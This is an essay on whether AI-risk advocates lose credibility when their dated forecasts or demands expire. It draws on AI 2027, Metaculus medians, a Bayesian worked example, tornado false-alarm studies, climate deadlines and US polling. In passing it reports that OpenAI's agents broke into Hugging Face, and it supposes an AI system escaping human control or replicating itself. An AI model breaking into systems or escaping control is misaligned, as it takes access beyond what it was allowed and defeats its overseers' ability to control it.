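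The federal effort to override state AI laws also predates GPT-5. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Dean Ball, who left the White House that August, recalled that Trump had called for a federal framework to override state laws when he announced his AI plan in July. In the autumn, supporters in Congress tried again, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He and his advisers mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back against China, an argument that is stronger if AI is advancing quickly.

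Some politicians still pushed for regulation. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. Campaigners also remained active, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and the *Statement on Superintelligence* both appeared within three months of the launch. The claim that AI was slowing down probably gave officials who already opposed regulation a convenient argument, but there is little sign that it changed how anyone voted.

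### Forecasts that were wrong

Advocates were more open to criticism when they, or the experts they relied on, had named dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September Mowshowitz, who usually takes Amodei's warnings seriously, called this "definitively false" and put the share at about 40% of all code and 20–25% of production code. A reader objected that Amodei might have meant only the code written at Anthropic. But in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written just over 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after the forecast. By that figure, the forecast was wrong for Anthropic too, although by then it looked more premature than absurd.

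Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute concluded that the superforecasters had underestimated progress, because they had also given chances of between 7% and 20% to the scores that AI systems reached on three other tests. The Olympiad result alone would have been weak evidence, since events with a 2.3% chance do occur. Few people used these misses to argue that sceptics had lost their credibility, perhaps because nobody had made headlines by predicting that AI would fail at mathematics.

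### Forecasts not yet due

Mowshowitz compared the claims of August 2025 to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great war had been a fever dream. Most of the forecasts that Krishnan considered disproven were for 2027 or later. One of the earliest came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote on 31 August 2025 that "powerful AI" would probably be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Anthropic uses the term for systems more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Clark's date, like the one for red lines, is 27 days away, but its passing may not show whether he was right, because a company could be able to build such a system without having done so, and outsiders could not check.

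The wording of a date can make a forecast seem due earlier than it is. In a New York Times essay that September, Marcus wrote that the chances of AGI "by 2027 now seem remote". Mowshowitz took this to mean before 2027 begins and accused him of moving the goalposts, because the forecasts Marcus was mocking were for some time *during* 2027. A reader replied that three leading AI models all interpreted "by 2027" as by the end of that year. Guterres's "by 2026" was ambiguous in the same way, and its two readings also differed by a full year.

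### Forecasts misreported as fixed dates

In September 2023, Max Tegmark looked back on the pause letter and told Albergotti that "the latest prediction" for AGI was 2026. He cited Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, for the claim that superintelligence would follow within a year. He may also have taken the 2026 date from Metaculus, since it was close to the median at the time for a question there about "weakly general" AI. That question sets a fairly low bar, requiring a single system to pass a short conversational test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The median was in the early 2030s for the site's more demanding question, which includes a long conversation with expert judges and assembling a model car.

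Tegmark said that he was "very humble" about not knowing when AGI would arrive, but he gave no probability and did not mention the later median. In the next question, his interviewer treated the forecast as a deadline, asking what needed to be done "in the next three years to prevent it".

In July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the demanding version. The first date had slipped by about two years in the three years since Tegmark's interview, while the second had barely moved. The earlier forecast of 2026, which was a median and not a promise, was probably too early by a few years, but much closer than the "decades away" that Tegmark said most experts had believed in 2020.

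The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might learn to automate its own development and reach superintelligence around the end of 2027. The scenario presented one plausible future. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 when it was published, and some of his co-authors expected AGI even later. Marcus nevertheless wrote after GPT-5's launch that "AGI in 2027" had been "marketing, not reality". Kokotajlo and his co-authors share the blame for this misreading, because they put the year in the title and the probabilities in supplements that few people read.

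In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI 2027 forecasters estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. That is only a rough guide, since the forecasters expected progress to speed up once AI could do more of the research.

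They have also revised their forecasts in both directions. In November 2025 Kokotajlo gave his median for AGI as about 2030. The next month his group released a new model that put the full automation of programming several years later than its April version had, mainly because the group had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. The Guardian reported in January that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that such articles contained serious errors and that the group had never been confident of 2027. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier because METR's horizons had grown faster than they expected.

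## Whether expired dates cost advocates credibility

The *AI 2027* forecasters never claimed to be sure of their year, but if 2027 passes without superintelligence, many people will remember only the title. A missed forecast like this would probably reduce trust in the forecasters somewhat, whereas an unmet demand probably has very little effect on trust in the campaigners who made it. No published study appears to have measured how an expired date affects trust in AI campaigners, so this conclusion rests mostly on reasoning about evidence and on research into weather warnings.

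### Two views of an expired date

Critics of dated warnings often cite the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, has raised this concern about forecasts of AGI by 2027. Garrison Lovely interviewed her for an MIT Technology Review collection, which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also fears "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". He thinks the warnings have already done harm by making governments covet the technology and distracting from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

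The argument that expired dates cost advocates credibility is most worrying for people who believe the danger is real, because a later warning could be correct and still be ignored. Most voters and legislators have no time to study AI, so they judge a source by its record. They remember a year more easily than the probability attached to it, and an opponent can point out a missed year in one sentence, while explaining it takes a paragraph. Few people outside the field can tell one campaign group from another, so advocates who never named a date may lose trust along with those who did. The loss would also be greatest after several misses, when the next warning may be the one that matters.

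The opposing view is that few people remember the date, but the attention it attracted lasts. When the pause letter's six months ran out, Axios judged that its organisers had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to persuade the world to slow AI down. It reported that the debate had deepened public unease and made it normal to express serious fears about AI. On this view, a campaign that avoids dates for fear of embarrassment risks being ignored, which is worse. An unmet demand can also reflect badly on whoever refused it. People who learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face had little reason to think less of those who had asked the company to stop in 2023.

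The two sides disagree about whether audiences remember expired dates and whether they see a refused demand as the campaigner's mistake.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an audience is 60% sure that a source is reliable, meaning a good judge of the risks of AI. The source forecasts that something will happen by a certain date, and it doesn't. The audience believes that such forecasts fail half the time when they come from a reliable source and 90% of the time when they come from an unreliable one. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a belief after new evidence, its confidence in the source should become

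(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 45%.

Now suppose the source had made a demand instead. Companies and governments refuse nearly everyone who asks them to stop or to sign a treaty, so the audience expects demands from reliable sources to go unmet 97% of the time and those from unreliable sources 99% of the time. After the date passes, its confidence should be

(0.6 × 0.97) / (0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.99) = 0.582 / 0.978 ≈ 60%.

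The audience learns almost nothing about an advocate from an unmet demand, because it expected the demand to fail whoever made it. The difference between missed forecasts and unmet demands grows with repetition. Confidence falls to about 20% after three missed forecasts, but it is still about 55% after ten unmet demands, a smaller drop than one wrong forecast causes.

Forecasters also have more to gain. A correct forecast would have raised confidence to about 88%. A campaign that won its demand would raise it to 82%, but with these numbers a campaign would win only about 2% of the time.

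The result depends on assuming that reliable and unreliable sources fail at almost the same rate. If reliable campaigners asked only for things they had some chance of getting, and failed 80% of the time, an unmet demand would lower confidence to about 55%. An audience may reasonably apply this reasoning to campaigners' political judgement. A diplomat could conclude that people who wanted an enforced global agreement in 15 months knew little about treaties, but still trust them on AI.

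The calculation for repeated misses also treats each one as separate evidence. If a campaign puts the same failed forecast in three documents, it has made one mistake, but an audience that counts three will lose too much trust. People may also lose too little trust if they forget each miss before the next.

### Demands that rest on forecasts

The distinction between a request and a prediction fails when a demand's date rests on a forecast, like the red-lines organisers' warning about a closing window, because listeners will notice different parts of the demand. Suppose half the audience in the example heard only the request and the other half heard a prediction that has since failed. The first half stays at about 60% and the second falls to 45%, for an average of about 52%. A campaigner can't control this split through drafting alone, because headlines and opponents also shape what people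 hear. The request for a weapons treaty risks less credibility than the red-lines call, since Guterres did not forecast a particular disaster for 2027 and moving the date to 2028 would not contradict any earlier factual claim.

Warnings that work can also make campaigners less credible. If governments had agreed on red lines and no AI system had ever replicated itself, sceptics could have called the danger imaginary, and nobody could have proved them wrong. Campaigners could have replied that the agreement prevented the harm, but they can't say that when a date passes with neither an agreement nor a disaster.

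### Tornado warnings

Most research on false alarms concerns weather. A tornado warning combines a forecast with a request to take shelter. Forecasters may lose credibility when residents take shelter and no tornado comes, but not when residents ignore the request and one does. The research therefore applies to AI campaigners only to the extent that their audience takes a date as a forecast rather than a demand.

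Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that come to nothing. Their statistical model covered tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. They estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4–11%.

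They also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse. Campaigners who prefer frequent warnings to late ones face a similar trade-off, though nobody has estimated its size for them.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no evidence that frequent false alarms made people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. It compared 4,162 responses from four surveys of residents of the southeastern United States with the actual false-alarm ratio in each county. The actual ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and it was unrelated to what they believed the ratio was. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. According to the paper,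 about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the warnings were more accurate than that.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. If people don't know how often local warnings are false alarms, it is unclear how false alarms could make them complacent. They might react to past false alarms without being able to estimate the rate, or they might say in a survey that they take shelter when they don't. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which avoids relying on self-reports, but they could not observe whether the victims had heard a warning and dismissed it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways their model missed.

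Even a settled answer about tornado warnings would apply poorly to AI campaigns. Residents of a tornado-prone county may hear many warnings in a few years, learn within the hour whether each was right, and can protect themselves without anyone's help. AI campaigns have named only a handful of dates since 2023, people still argue about whether some forecasts came true, and one voter can do almost nothing in response. With so few dates, the public has had little chance to learn a pattern, but each miss is also a larger share of what people know about the campaigners.

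### An experiment with false alarms

Laboratory research avoids some of these difficulties because the experimenter decides how often the warnings are wrong. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports such an experiment, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes it in more detail. The researchers recruited 388 psychology students and analysed the results of 354. Each student managed an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

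Most of the students received advice from a computer program. The experimenters varied how cautious it was, so some students heard many false alarms and others heard fewer. A comparison group saw only the temperature forecast. The table gives LeClerc's figures, with the missed nights calculated from his counts. A compliance score of 1.00 means the advice did not change what students did, and higher scores mean they followed it more.

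| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the program less when it gave more false alarms, but the whole range was less than half a point on a six-point scale. Students with the fewest false alarms reported the most trust, yet on average the advice did not change their decisions. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes put them off. A source may give few false alarms because it also fails to warn of real dangers, and people notice those failures too.

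Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing, and this helped more than cutting false alarms. With the program's threshold at 20%, showing the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions. Average trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 30% without showing the probability did not significantly change any of these measures.

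AI forecasters could reasonably take this as a reason to give probabilities with their dates. But in LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was only about 17–23%, which still justified salting, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw a plain temperature forecast. Many AI campaigners are warning about the same kind of danger, one that may be unlikely in any given year but would be very damaging. Saying "a 20% chance by 2028" may protect their reputation but persuade fewer people to act.

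The experiment is a limited guide to politics. The students played for a few dollars and got immediate feedback. In every version more than half of the warnings were false, so the results don't show how people treat a source that is usually right. In an earlier version, students followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it, but people seem more patient outside a laboratory. LeClerc cites a 1991 analysis of hurricanes by Baker, who found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. He also cites research on warning systems by Cotté and colleagues, who linked tolerance of false alarms to understanding what had caused them.

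### Climate deadlines

Climate campaigns are a closer match, since they also ask governments to act together against a danger most voters can't observe for themselves. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. Headline writers turned this into a warning that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" to the early end of a range of 12 to 34 years.

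"Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous" accepts that a deadline for climate action created urgency and may have helped the youth climate movement grow. But it argues that the deadline could provoke "cynical, cry-wolf responses" and damage the credibility of climate science if the expected disaster doesn't arrive on time. A countdown suggests sudden disaster when time runs out, whereas most climate damage is likely to be gradual or intermittent. The paper also argues that deadlines appeal mainly to people who are already worried and alienate others, which makes lasting agreement between political parties harder.

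They also argue that a government facing a deadline may look for an extension instead of cutting emissions. It could, for example, let the temperature exceed the limit for a while and treat the date when it falls back as the one that counts. Governments could do something similar with AI red lines by calling an existing declaration the agreement that campaigners had wanted. Campaigners would then have to either accept a weak text as a success or explain why it was not one.

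Asayama and colleagues wrote a commentary and did not measure trust before or after any date, so their cry-wolf argument is a prediction that may be wrong. It also depends partly on climate change being gradual, whereas an AI system's escape from human control might be sudden. In that case, the image of a cliff edge would be less misleading, although nobody could say where the edge was.

In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in Nature. They called for emissions cuts by 2020 and warned that if emissions kept rising after that, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the three years were over. Once governments had missed the date, anyone still campaigning for the Paris goals had to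 explain why they were worth pursuing. They could say that the goals were now nearly out of reach, which might discourage supporters, or that the original warning had been too strong. The seven would have avoided this problem if they had asked for the same cuts by 2020 and said only that delay would make the goals harder to reach.

### Opinion polls since 2023

Polls don't show a fall in support for AI campaigners' proposals after September 2023, which might have happened if expired dates had badly damaged the campaigners' public standing. But the polls are a poor test. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare and that most surveys record opinion only once. Nearly all the useful figures also come from the United States.

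In April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed one. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for the pause and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no opposing argument. This wording probably raised support. In October 2025, two years after the pause letter expired, a poll from the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow and heavily regulated development. The Institute has an interest in the result, and its proposed pause depended on proof of safety instead of lasting six months, so the small difference between the two polls' support for a pause means little. But a large majority for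 pausing in 2025 would be surprising if the failed request of 2023 had discredited the idea.

A few pollsters have repeated the same or nearly the same question. The most useful series come from YouGov (2025), Quinnipiac University (2026) and Gallup (2026).

| Share of Americans who | Earlier readings | Latest reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023; 37% in March 2025 | 43% in June 2025 | YouGov |
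| Expect AI to have negative effects on society | 34% in December 2024; 40% in March 2025 | 47% in June 2025 | YouGov |
| Are very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (workers only) | 24% in May 2023; 21% in April 2025 | 30% in March 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% in 2025 | 27% in 2026 | Gallup |

Concern about extinction fell by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025. The pause letter's deadline passed during that period, but the drop is weak evidence that the missed deadline made advocates less credible. The first poll came only weeks after GPT-4 and the letter, when the warnings were new and prominent, so concern would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Workers' concern about their jobs also dipped slightly by 2025, though the letter had set no date for mass unemployment. Concern about extinction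 then rose by six points in three months, which would be odd if people had begun to dismiss the warnings.

The slowdown claims of August 2025 don't seem to have reassured the public for long either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, found that a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In May, an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the same poll, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic.

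These questions measure worry about AI, not trust in the people who warn about it. Worry can rise while trust falls, since someone who loses work to AI may come to fear it and still regard the campaigners as cranks. Gallup's question about trust in businesses comes closer. That trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, but some of them may have turned to campaigners and others may distrust everyone involved. Pollsters also regularly ask about trust in scientists, but the answers can't isolate the reputation of the few who signed letters about AI. A pollster would have to name the campaigners, or at least describe them, and ask the same question before and after a date passed.

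### People who signed again

Bengio, Russell, Marcus and Tegmark signed the red-lines call even though the pause they had requested in a 2023 letter never happened. Marcus signed despite mild regret about that letter. The organisers chose whom to invite, so they evidently did not think the letter had discredited its signatories.

This is evidence that a failed demand need not ruin a prominent scientist's credibility, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. Bengio and Russell owe their standing to decades of research, and the pause letter is a small part of their record. Anyone it embarrassed would not have signed again, and nobody would have noticed.

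The signatories also had little reason to feel let down when the date passed, because most of those whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned in 2023 had not expected a pause. One of them, the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, said that people who sign such a document obviously don't agree with everything in it and have to weigh it up.

The less famous signatories would provide a better test. A researcher could count how many people signed both the pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and ask a sample of those who signed only the first why they didn't sign the second. Some would not have signed because they never heard of it. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

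### Legislators, diplomats and researchers

In legislatures, missed dates have mainly given arguments to people who already opposed regulation. White House officials used GPT-5's reception this way, but they were attacking forecasts rather than demands. Unmet demands are less useful to opponents, since it would be strange to criticise campaigners for being ignored by the industry. The officials' posts also treated everyone worried about AI as one group of "doomers", so a wrong forecast by a few people could hurt the rest. But opponents' use of an argument doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. Showing that would require evidence about undecided legislators, and no study appears to have interviewed or surveyed them about it.

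Diplomats are probably the most forgiving audience, because they know why a text failed, and Cotté's research suggests that people are more tolerant when they know the reason for a failure. In October 2026, when it was clear that a treaty on autonomous weapons could not be concluded by the end of the year, 163 states still voted for negotiations. Their votes reflect support for the policy more than trust in those who proposed the date, but states would have been less likely to vote this way if the missed date had embarrassed the campaign.

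Diplomats may, however, stop taking the *dates* seriously. A government that ignored "by 2026" without penalty has learned that it can probably ignore the next deadline too. Guterres's request for a framework on AI risks within a year may therefore carry less force than the date he set in 2023, even with officials who respect him and share his concerns. A campaign could limit this loss by attaching a consequence to the new date, such as a promise from willing governments to begin talks elsewhere if it passes.

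AI researchers are better able than most people to judge a forecast by its stated probability, so they should be the least troubled by one wrong forecast. They may be more critical of claims that were vague or overconfident from the start. Little evidence exists beyond individual complaints such as Reid Hoffman's, because researchers do not appear to have been surveyed repeatedly about how much they trust the main advocacy groups.

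An inexpensive experiment could partly answer whether expired dates reduce the public's trust in advocates. Researchers could give a new warning about AI to three randomly chosen groups and ask how much they trusted its source. One group would first read that the source had made a demand that companies refused, another would read that its earlier forecast had failed, and the third would read nothing about its past. With about 170 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in trust from 60% to 45% at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a fall to 55% would take about 1,500 per group. Detecting the half-point fall predicted in the worked example for an unmet demand would take about 150,000, so a study of ordinary size could show only that the damage was small. Participants would also have just read about the missed date, whereas most voters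 will have forgotten it.
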